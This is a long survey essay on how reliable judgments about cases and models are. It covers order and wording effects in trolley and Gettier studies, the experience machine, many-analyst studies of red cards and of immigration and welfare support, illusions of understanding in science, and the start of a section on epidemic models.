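Some of the best-known cases in ethics concern a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people think pushing is worse. Many philosophers explain this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

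Psychologists reported in the 1990s that the order of such cases affects what ordinary people say about them. Philosophers could reply that ordinary people are the wrong ones to ask. Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, argued that surveys of the public give no good reason to distrust the traditional method, in which philosophers judge a case using their own grasp of the concept.

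In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested professional philosophers and found order effects about as large as other people's. They repeated the test in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. The table shows how many people gave the two choices the same moral rating.

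| Who answered | Same rating, Push first | Same rating, Switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 | 73% | 54% |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics, 2012 | 75% | 50% |
| All respondents, 2015 | 45% | 24% |
| Professors specializing in ethics, 2015 | 56% | 26% |
| Other philosophers, 2015 | 52% | 42% |

The last two rows also include people who read a version in which the bystander drops the victim through a trapdoor.

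In 2015, people's opinions of pushing someone hardly depended on the order in which they read the cases. But people rated diverting the trolley 3.2 on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) when they read about it first, and 4.2 when they had just read about pushing or dropping someone. Perhaps those who had condemned one killing felt they had to be consistent about the next.

Each person saw the stories in a random order, so the gap between the columns is the minimum share of answers that depended on order. For all respondents in 2015 the gap is 21 points, so at least a fifth would have answered differently if they had seen the stories in the other order. The other four-fifths may have had settled views.

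Neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. Half the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, and the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion no less than those who didn't.

The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. They can save 200 for certain, or gamble on a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when they described how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent. Some readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the safe option better.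 Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because people who had just answered a similar question with the opposite wording showed a weaker preference.

In 2012, the order of the cases also seemed to influence philosophers' general principles. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after seeing Switch first, compared with 46 per cent after seeing Push first. This would be more damaging than an effect on verdicts alone, since it would mean that an arbitrary detail can influence the theory too. But the result is less secure, because the 2015 figures did not really differ (59 and 62 per cent).

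Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people might learn something from the first case that justifies changing their view of the second. Schwitzgebel doubts that many professional philosophers learned anything from such a familiar case. Regina Rini suggested that philosophers who have taught trolley cases for years should remember their answers, so perhaps the order affected only those who had never made up their minds. The 2015 data on stable opinions count against this, but Rini replied that people dislike calling their professional opinions unstable, so their own reports may not identify whose opinions are stable. A better test would use philosophers who have relied on a particular verdict in print.

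Philosophical training may reduce some of these effects. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe five such tests on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers by drawing a shark towards himself, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Laypeople agreed more that he should do so when the question mentioned the swimmers' survival than when it mentioned the fisherman's death, while philosophers showed no significant difference. The effect on laypeople seems real, but the philosophers' advantage may be due to chance, since the difference between the two groups would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five tests. The wording of the disease case clearly affected philosophers.

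In *Intuition and Its Critics*, Stich and Tobia list many other influences on verdicts, including typefaces, comedy clips, soap and dirty pizza boxes. Some of these findings are doubtful. In 2014, David Johnson and colleagues repeated two experiments on cleanliness and moral judgement with much larger samples and found no effect. The evidence for the effects of order and of the disease wording is much stronger.

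### Knowledge in different countries

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a person can have a true belief and good reasons for it without having knowledge. In one later example, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He is unaware that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob is right only by luck, and most philosophers say he doesn't know that Jill drives an American car.

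For *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave this story to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Nearly 30 per cent of those with a Western background said that Bob really knows, compared with more than half of those with an East Asian background and more than 60 per cent of those with a South Asian background. They concluded that philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions may be describing only the intuitions of their own culture.

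The two Asian groups had only 23 students each, so a figure near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. According to FORRT's database of replications, Kim and Yuan repeated the test from *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* in 2015 and found no difference between cultures.

Weinberg's co-author Stephen Stich then joined Edouard Machery and others in a larger project. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and he rushes there. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Participants had to say whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital.

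People's answers depend partly on how the question is worded. When the choice was between "he knows" and "he doesn't know", most Bengali speakers said that people in such stories knew. When it was between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows, but he doesn't actually know", a majority in every country denied knowledge. People rarely chose the longer option when the story described a clear case of knowledge, which suggests that the wording alone did not lead them to choose it.

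*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, a later study by Machery, Stich and colleagues, tested the same hospital story on 2,230 people at 24 sites. With the longer wording, about 70 to 90 per cent of people denied that Paul knew at 23 of the sites. The exception was a sample of only 21 Bedouins in Israel. With the plain question, clear majorities denied that Paul knew at six sites and said that he did at five. At the other 13, answers were too evenly split to show a clear majority either way.

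Personality was also related to the verdicts, though nobody has explained why. If 80 per cent of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knew, the researchers' estimates imply that only about 60 per cent of the most conscientious would. People who did well on three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers were also more likely to agree with the philosophers. This gives some support to the view that careful thinkers give better verdicts, though earlier studies of other cases found no such link.

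Hall, Schmidt and Wagge (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, describe a further test by many laboratories. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in Gettier cases. The gap varied from story to story, so people may have been responding partly to details unrelated to knowledge, such as what the main character was like.

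### What agreement can establish

In 2019 the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that intuitions are surprisingly robust across demographic groups. Experimenters had repeatedly found an odd pattern in one population, expected it to be local, and then found it elsewhere. Knobe himself discovered one such pattern with a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan without caring about its effect on the environment. If the plan does damage, most people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but if it does good, few say he helped it intentionally. Hindi speakers show the same asymmetry as Americans.

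Machery and Stich replied, in statements published in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, that Knobe had relied on a selective sample of studies and that a wider sample shows significant variation. They and Knobe disagree partly about what to count. If 70 per cent of people in one country and 90 per cent in another deny that Paul knows, the majority verdict is the same, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation. Knobe seems right about most of the famous patterns, and the early claim of opposite majorities on Gettier cases has not held up.

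Broad agreement makes it unlikely that a verdict is just a habit of English-speaking philosophers. How much more it shows depends on whether the philosopher's theory is about people's concepts or about the things themselves, a distinction Stich and Tobia draw. If a philosopher wants to know whether people everywhere distinguish knowledge from lucky true belief, the answers from 23 sites are direct evidence that they do, at least when the question draws attention to the difference. Verdicts support a theory of what is morally right only on the further assumption that they tend to match the moral facts.

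Agreement alone cannot support that assumption, because people can share a source of error. In *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, Mizrahi compares imagined cases to visual illusions, such as the two equal lines that seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. Asking more people which line is longer wouldn't correct the error. Anyone can check the lines with a ruler, but we have no comparable way to check judgments about moral permissibility. The comparison shows how a unanimous verdict could be wrong, but not that most imagined cases are like illusions, since eyesight is usually reliable.

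Disagreement is more informative than agreement in one respect. If two groups understand a story the same way, mean the same thing by "know" and give opposite answers, at least one group is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

### The experience machine

People can also agree on a verdict because of something in the story that the author did not intend to test. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they wanted. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Many philosophers have used the story to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. When Dan Weijers asked students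 Nozick's question in a 2014 study, 84 per cent said they would not plug in.

But refusing Nozick's machine also means keeping the life one already has. In Felipe De Brigard's 2010 reversal of the story, an official tells you that, by mistake, you have been living in an experience machine all along, and offers to disconnect you. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most should want to be disconnected.

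| What De Brigard told students about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing about what it was like | 46% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

Attachment to the status quo could produce both results. Let *r* be how much someone prefers reality to the machine, with negative values if they prefer the machine, and let *s* be the extra weight they give to whatever life they have now. They refuse Nozick's offer if *r* + *s* is above zero, but they leave De Brigard's machine only if *r* − *s* is above zero. Anyone whose *r* lies between −*s* and *s* will turn down both offers. This includes people who mildly prefer the machine, though Nozick would take their refusal to plug in as a preference for reality.

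Weijers's figure and De Brigard's first one give a rough idea of how many people this might be. If the same population had answered both questions, and nobody had switched just for the sake of change, 54 per cent would choose reality either way, 16 per cent would choose the machine either way, and 30 per cent would keep whatever they had. People with a firm preference would still favour reality by a wide margin, though a smaller one than the answers to Nozick's question suggest.

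That estimate is fragile because the two questions differ in other ways. Nozick's machine offers a wonderful life, whereas De Brigard's first group was not told which life would be more pleasant, so curiosity may have led some to leave. Choosing to stay does not necessarily show bias either, because a person who leaves the machine gives up everyone they have ever loved, and may reasonably mind this even after learning that those people were simulations.

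Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half their life in a machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Weijers also found that many people who rejected Nozick's offer had not accepted the story's assumptions. Some worried that the machine would break down, although the story rules this out.

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. This suggests that the tank and electrodes put people off, but the pill may also seem to leave them more in touch with the real world, and Nozick thought that contact was what they cared about. Removing one unwanted influence on people's answers can easily change the influence being tested. The experiments therefore suggest that Nozick's story doesn't refute hedonism,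 but they don't give much reason to believe hedonism either.

### Imagined and real trolley choices

Psychologists have often used answers to trolley problems as a guide both to what people think they ought to do and to what they would do, though these are different questions. In 2018 Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared the two at Ghent University in Belgium. They showed students a cage with five mice and a cage with one, and said a machine would soon give the five a painful but non-lethal electric shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. The students didn't know when they decided that no mouse would be shocked.

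In this apparently real situation, 84 per cent pressed the button. In a separate group that only imagined it, 66 per cent said they would. The share who would let the five mice suffer was about twice as high in the imagined case (34 per cent) as in the apparently real one (16 per cent). The students had also answered standard trolley-type questions beforehand. Their answers did not predict who would press the button, but did help to predict how uncomfortable people felt about the decision.

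Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied that psychologists mainly use trolley cases to study how people think, and that the cases can be useful for this even if people's answers don't predict their behaviour. This is a fair defence of much of the research, but not of using a questionnaire to infer what people would do in an emergency. The experiment also doesn't settle what people would do to other humans, because someone willing to shock a mouse might not be willing to shock a child.

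Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues had already run an experiment with a human recipient in 2012, though it did not involve sacrificing one person for several. Participants could keep up to £20 or give up some of it to spare another person electric shocks. When the money and shocks seemed real, participants kept far more than people who had only read a short description said they would. When the researchers added details to the description, including how much money was at stake and what would happen to the other person, people's predictions came closer to what participants actually did. At least part of the error therefore came from what the short description left out.

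The results of these experiments count against the idea that people can tell how they would act just by looking inward. But none of the experiments shows which choice is right. A philosopher who thinks it wrong to divert the shock can still say that most of the Ghent students acted wrongly.

### What philosophers make of the results

Machery draws the most severe conclusion from the surveys. In his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he argues that philosophers should suspend judgement about many of their favourite cases and give up questions that only such cases could answer. His attack is narrower than Thagard's because he explains why these cases in particular should cause trouble. They describe unusual situations, surround the important facts with vivid but irrelevant ones, and separate features that normally go together. In Push, for instance, saving the most lives requires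 violence. Machery makes the same complaint for general readers in *Common sense is not a good guide to reality*.

One of the best objections to Machery's view comes from his own surveys. The hospital story is unusual and separates true belief from knowledge, yet people in very different places gave the same verdict. Machery can answer that agreement between countries does not explain the differences between personalities, and that nobody knows whose judgement to prefer. But a difference between 80 and 60 per cent is a weak reason for everyone to suspend judgement, unless the two groups are equally likely to be right. His advice to suspend judgement is more persuasive for Switch, where a person's answer can depend on the previous question.

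Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers should keep using cases but stop treating every verdict as a fact that theories must fit. In *Heuristics*, a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson (2023) traces many verdicts to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually give the right answer. One is that small changes don't matter. If Mary is in London and takes a step, people assume she is still in London, and they are nearly always right. But if they applied the rule to every step of her walk to Scotland, they would conclude that she was still in London when she arrived.

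If some verdicts are mistaken, a theory that fits every verdict will fit the mistakes too. Statisticians call a similar problem overfitting, where a curve passes through every data point, including the inaccurate ones, and so predicts new points badly. Suppose a philosopher has 20 verdicts, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A theory that matches all of them therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of being wrong about at least one case, and a simpler theory that misses one or two may be closer to the truth.

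This proposal risks letting philosophers blame a heuristic for any verdict that conflicts with their theory. Williamson replies that a proposed heuristic has to be simple, quick and useful in daily life, and that psychologists can test whether people use it. This is a sensible safeguard if someone tests the heuristic before the theorist decides which verdicts to discard, but his chapter leaves most of that testing to others.

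A third group, including Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch, denies that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence. On this view, a good author argues for the verdict on a case, and readers should assess the argument. Cohnitz (2020), in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, adds that many imagined cases serve other purposes. For example, if the Sun suddenly vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once according to Newton's theory, but only after about eight minutes according to Einstein's. The case illustrates a difference between the two theories, whether or not either outcome feels right.

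This describes some of philosophy well, but Mizrahi points out that when Frank Jackson introduced the story of Mary the colour scientist, his only support for the claim that she learns something was that it seems "just obvious". An author who does give an argument may still need a verdict about a case to support one of its premises. Someone might argue that Bob doesn't know what Jill drives because he is right only by luck, and luck rules out knowledge. Surveys about Bob would then matter less, but the author would still have to support the claim about luck, usually by describing another case.

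## Studies of how researchers choose their models

Most participants in the belief-bias experiments judged arguments that other people had written. Researchers who build a model make dozens of choices themselves, usually in private, and readers rarely learn which alternatives they tried and dropped. Many-analyst studies make some of those choices visible. The organizers give many teams the same data and question, and each team chooses its own method. Any difference in the results therefore comes from how the teams analyzed the data.

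A team's specification is its choice of outcome to measure, cases to include, variables to control for and statistical method. Analysts have less freedom than an economist who invents a market, because they have to fit their models to data. But they also decide which inputs to leave out when they choose control variables, and they too may prefer one conclusion to another.

### Red cards in football

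In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 research teams whether referees give more red cards to footballers with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

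The organizers expressed each team's result as an odds ratio, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players got significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables.

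The range of estimates overstates the disagreement. Nineteen of the 29 estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.5, and the highest was so imprecise that its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 79. Still, a team picked at random would have had a 31 per cent chance of reporting no significant effect.

Before the teams received the data, their leaders rated how likely it was that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. These ratings correlated only weakly with the teams' final estimates (0.14, not statistically significant). The leaders' beliefs when they submitted their final reports had a correlation of 0.43 with the estimates, so they seem to have adjusted their beliefs to their results rather than the reverse. But 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate influence of initial beliefs on the estimates. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect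 it only about a third of the time.

One episode shows how an unexpected result can attract scrutiny. After the teams had shared their findings, one leader noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The data listed only each player's current club and league but counted red cards from his whole career, which was a good reason to drop these controls. The organizers asked the ten teams that had used the controls to rerun their models without them, and let those teams revise their final answers. If every team had found a significant effect, the analysts might never have noticed the problem.

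In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue that the teams' results differed mainly because the question was unclear. Suppose defenders get more red cards than forwards and skin tone varies with position. A team that compares players in the same position is asking whether referees treat similar players alike, while a team that ignores position is asking whether darker-skinned players get more red cards for any reason. Both teams could be right, just as the combined and separate admission figures at Berkeley were both correct.

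### Immigration and support for social programmes

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test a politically sensitive claim, that immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care. The data came from an international survey with waves between 1985 and 2016. Every team first reproduced part of an earlier study, which had mostly found no such effect, and then designed its own test. The organizers tried to remove any reason to prefer one answer by promising co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the result, and by asking teams to submit a plan before running their own models.

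One team decided that it could not test the hypothesis with the data, and another's models produced no numbers. The other 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. Just over half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable in 12.

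Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread using 107 recorded features of the teams and their models. Research design choices explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' own characteristics explained at most 1.2 per cent. About 95 per cent of the variation remained unexplained, as did 82 per cent of the variation between teams. Neither expertise nor prior attitudes to immigration were significantly linked to the results.

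The data and the specification together determine the result, yet the recorded choices explained very little. One possible reason is that the effect of one choice can depend on another. Suppose that analysts make two choices, each between A and B, with all four combinations equally common, and that their estimate is +1 if the two choices match and −1 if they differ. For either choice, the average estimate is zero under both A and B, so someone who studied that choice alone would conclude that it made no difference, even though the two choices together determine the estimate completely.

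In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the sociologist Per Engzell (2023) thinks the variation is less alarming than it sounds. He points out that the survey had six questions about different policies and that the organizers supplied two measures of immigration, so the teams were testing several hypotheses, and much of the variation was between estimates from the same team. The earlier study's 174 estimates had also included both positive and negative values, and most of the new estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. Engzell's points make the results less troubling for anyone who wants to know about immigration, but a reader of a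 single published paper would still see only the specification its authors preferred.

### Views on immigration and choice of model

Before they began, the researchers in the immigration study rated what their country should do with its immigration laws, from 0 (make them tougher) to 6 (relax them). Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used these answers to sort the 71 teams into three groups. They called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member had answered 1 or 2 (nobody had answered 0).

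| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | −0.057 | – | 0.027 |
| Average score from other researchers | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

A positive estimate means that immigration is associated with more support for social programmes. The average estimates of the two outer groups differed by only 0.033, in the direction one would expect if views had influenced results. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience, statistical skill and academic discipline, the gap grew to 0.085. This gap is large compared with the spread of the estimates, four-fifths of which lay between −0.071 and 0.052, but it is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. After the same adjustments, an estimate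 from an anti-immigration team was 27 percentage points more likely to be both strongly negative and statistically significant than one from a pro-immigration team.

Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed this link between researchers' views and their results because it controlled for the teams' specifications. If views affect results through the choice of specification, controlling for specification removes that effect. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Breznau and colleagues had also compared views directly with each team's average result and found no significant link.

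Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the answers about different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by net arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

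The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. To see how much the choices mattered, Borjas and Breznau replaced each estimate with the average for its combination and compared the groups again. The gap between the groups was then 0.058, or 68 per cent of the original 0.085. The share was 54 per cent when they measured teams' views in another way.

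Both shares are probably too high. If only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is the team's own average. The choices then appear to explain the team's result perfectly, even if something else produced it. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this could easily have happened several times.

The researchers had also rated one another's methods without knowing who had used them or what results they gave. Moderate teams got the best scores. This could mean that strong views led to worse research, but Borjas and Breznau suggest that reviewers may have favoured conventional methods, which tended to reproduce the earlier finding of no effect. An unusual method might still be closer to the truth. Lower scores also didn't match larger differences in results. Pro-immigration teams scored lowest, but after adjustment their results were closer to the moderate teams' results than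 those of anti-immigration teams were.

The study can show only an association, because researchers' views on immigration were not assigned at random. Researchers who favour immigration may differ from the others in training, country or knowledge of earlier work, and any of these could affect their choice of model. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for some of these differences, and their result hardly changed when they also adjusted for whether researchers had expected the hypothesis to be true. But only nine teams were classed as anti-immigration, and some researchers may have hidden unpopular opinions.

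The data also don't show how the teams arrived at their specifications. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may, without meaning to mislead, stop looking for alternatives once they find an appealing result. That would be an accidental version of Pfleiderer's cherry-picking. The teams' advance plans should have made this harder, although every team had already gained some experience with the survey by reproducing the earlier study.

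### The dispute over four teams

Within months, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) challenged the new result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but say that the link depends on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for discipline by comparing teams with similar academic backgrounds. A team alone in its category has no other team to be compared with, so it adds nothing to the estimated link. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this removed four teams with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the coding so that these teams counted, the link was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

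According to a blog post about the comment, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl object that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline should have been hiding it. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 specifications and found a significant link only in the original one and two close variants. A reader of the post questions whether supporters of immigration would want the supposedly pro-immigration result. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, so a team's views on immigration law do not show which answer it would have liked.

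In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism and call the claim of a coding error "simply false". Comparing like with like does normally mean leaving out a team that has no counterpart. But if the result depends on how four teams are sorted into disciplines, it is fragile whether or not anyone made an error. In their original article, Borjas and Breznau had reported similar results with two other ways of classifying disciplines, and a link with a *P* value below 0.10 in 88 per cent of 883 specifications. That seems to contradict the critics' 3 out of 84, but neither count can settle the dispute because each side chose which specifications to count.

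In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas observe that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and judged none of them robust. They suggest that the critics may be biased too. That is possible, but the critics may also choose studies that already look doubtful. Silberzahn and colleagues warned in 2018 that published reanalyses would nearly always disagree with the originals, because few journals would print one that agreed. None of this shows whether the criticism of this study is right. Because the unadjusted gap is small and the result is sensitive to coding, the study is weak evidence that the teams' views influenced their results.

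The evidence is better that researchers' views affect how they judge other people's work, because experimenters can randomly assign the conclusion each reviewer sees. Borjas and Breznau describe two such experiments. In 1975, Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz sent psychologists a manuscript about students who had occupied a college building. The copies differed only in whether the activists were better or worse adjusted than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists were better adjusted. In 2022, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud gave Norwegian researchers an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. Those who read a version with a left-liberal conclusion thought the research design was better, although every version had the same design. These experiments show that trained researchers can judge a method by its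 conclusion, but the participants were reviewing finished studies, not choosing models.

### Illusions of understanding

Researchers may also stop examining a model because it works well, whatever their politics. The psychologist Richard Shiffrin, the statistician Stephen Stigler and Frank Keil, who helped discover the illusion of explanatory depth, make this argument in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026). They say that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a precise mathematical model strengthens this illusion. A model that predicts well can seem to have identified the causes even when it has not. Scientists have less reason to investigate further when an account satisfies them or fits their data.

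One of their examples is a problem that the diarist Samuel Pepys put to Isaac Newton in 1693. Pepys wanted to know which of three bets was most likely to win: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly chose the first and calculated the chances properly, but he also gave a general argument that was wrong. He argued that a player with six dice wins whenever a six appears, while a player with twelve can throw a six and still lose. This ignores the extra dice, which make sixes more common. The argument also doesn't use the chance that a die shows a six, so it would apply equally to loaded dice, for which the first bet is not always the most likely to win.

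| Bet | Fair dice | Dice that show a six one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| At least one six with 6 dice | 66.5% | 82.2% |
| At least two sixes with 12 dice | 61.9% | 84.2% |
| At least three sixes with 18 dice | 59.7% | 86.5% |

With the loaded dice, the order of the bets reverses. Someone who tested Newton's reason only on fair dice would find that it always led to the right bet, and would learn nothing about the input it leaves out.

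Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue from examples and did not measure how often scientists are mistaken about their own understanding. Their longest example is linear regression, which they say most scientists use without understanding it deeply. The immigration study gives them some support. Breznau helped write a first paper that found no link between researchers' views and their results, and a second that found one. The second paper says the first used the wrong regression for the purpose.

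Several commentators think the essay stretches the word "illusion" too far. One objection is that partial understanding is still understanding. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why they have that shape, and lacking the explanation did not mean Kepler was deceived. This is a good objection to calling all incomplete knowledge an illusion, but it does not apply to a scientist who mistakes a description for an explanation or doesn't know where a model stops working.

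*Scientific Misunderstanding* (2026) criticizes the essay for not defining an illusion of understanding clearly enough and for treating explanation as little more than stating causes. In *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (2026), Haaf and colleagues similarly suggest that the essay's vagueness could encourage the illusions it warns about. The vagueness also matters for estimating how common the problem is. Rozenblit and Keil could measure their illusion because people rated their understanding before and after trying to explain a device. Nobody can do the same for scientists without first deciding what a good enough explanation would contain.

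*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* (2026) argues that the limits of individual scientists are not failures of science as a whole. People know different things, and a community can correct what each member misses. Perry corrected Kelvin, and Auspurg and Brüderl at least showed how much the ideology result depends on particular choices. But correction requires somebody to keep looking, and it can be slow. Scientists blamed Kelvin's error on radioactivity for most of a century. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* (2026) accepts that every theory involves some illusion and says the harm begins when scientists become complacent and stop trying to improve their understanding.

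In another commentary, *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, Cruz (2026) worries that scientists who hand their reasoning to language models will lose the practice that improves their own understanding. Cruz also argues that such models cannot become thinking machines, because nothing in their design requires them to be consistent. The worry about practice does not depend on that claim, since scientists would probably hand over even more of their reasoning to a model that reasoned well. Borjas and Breznau warn that AI could make it much easier for researchers to search through specifications until one gives the answer they want, though they add that AI might also learn to detect such bias.

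## Models compared with outcomes, physical limits and their own code

The immigration study showed that research teams disagreed but could not show which was right. Outsiders can sometimes check a model by comparing it with later events, a physical limit or what its own code does. They have done this with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, a cost estimate for meat grown in tanks and a forecast of progress in AI.

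### Epidemics with a fixed contact rate

A standard epidemic model sorts people into four groups. *S* is the share of the population who can still catch the disease, *E* the share who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, *I* the share who are infectious, and *R* the share who have recovered or died. New infections occur at a rate *βSI*, where *β*, the contact rate, combines how often people meet with how easily the disease spreads. If people become infectious at a rate *μ* and stop being infectious at a rate *γ*, then

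d*S*/d*t* = −*βSI*, d*E*/d*t* = *βSI* − *μE*, d*I*/d*t* = *μE* − *γI*, d*R*/d*t* = *γI*.

Each infectious person infects *βS*/*γ* others on average, a number epidemiologists call the effective reproduction number. If *β* is fixed, this number can only fall, because *S* falls as people catch the disease. An outbreak that starts with the number above 1 therefore grows to a single peak and then declines. If early measures keep *β* below *γ*, the outbreak fades from the start.

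*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses a transmission rate, *β*, of 0.5 a day and an infectious period of six days, so the first cases infect three people each. Infections peak when only a third of the population can still catch the disease. With these settings, in a population of 10 million where 1 per cent of infected people die, deaths would peak at roughly 3,700 a day and total about 94,000.

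In *Frame Error*, the blogger linch writes that many of the top models of 2020 treated the reproduction number as fixed and predicted either early suppression or rapid spread until herd immunity, and that neither happened. This describes the simplest models fairly but is too harsh on some of the best known. Imperial College London's model changed the contact rate when governments imposed or lifted restrictions, and it projected second waves, which some places then had. Early forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle wrongly assumed that deaths would follow a bell curve, falling as fast as they had risen. Neither model accounted for people changing their behaviour because of the epidemic itself.

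### Why a reaction to deaths produces a plateau

Weitz and colleagues added that reaction by dividing the contact rate by 1 + (*δ*/*δ*c)ᵏ. Here *δ* is the current number of deaths a day, *δ*c is the number at which people halve their risky contacts, and *k* sets how sharply they respond. In the total-effect formula, infections now indirectly affect their own growth through contacts.

Infections stop growing when each infectious person infects exactly one other. Writing *R*₀ for *β*/*γ*, this happens when

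*R*₀*S* = 1 + (*δ*/*δ*c)ᵏ.

Early on, *S* is close to 1, so deaths settle near *δ*c(*R*₀ − 1)^(1/*k*). If people halve their contacts at 50 deaths a day and *k* is 2, that is 50 × √2, or about 71 deaths a day. People cut their contacts further when deaths rise above that level, so infections fall, and they relax when deaths drop below it, so infections grow again.

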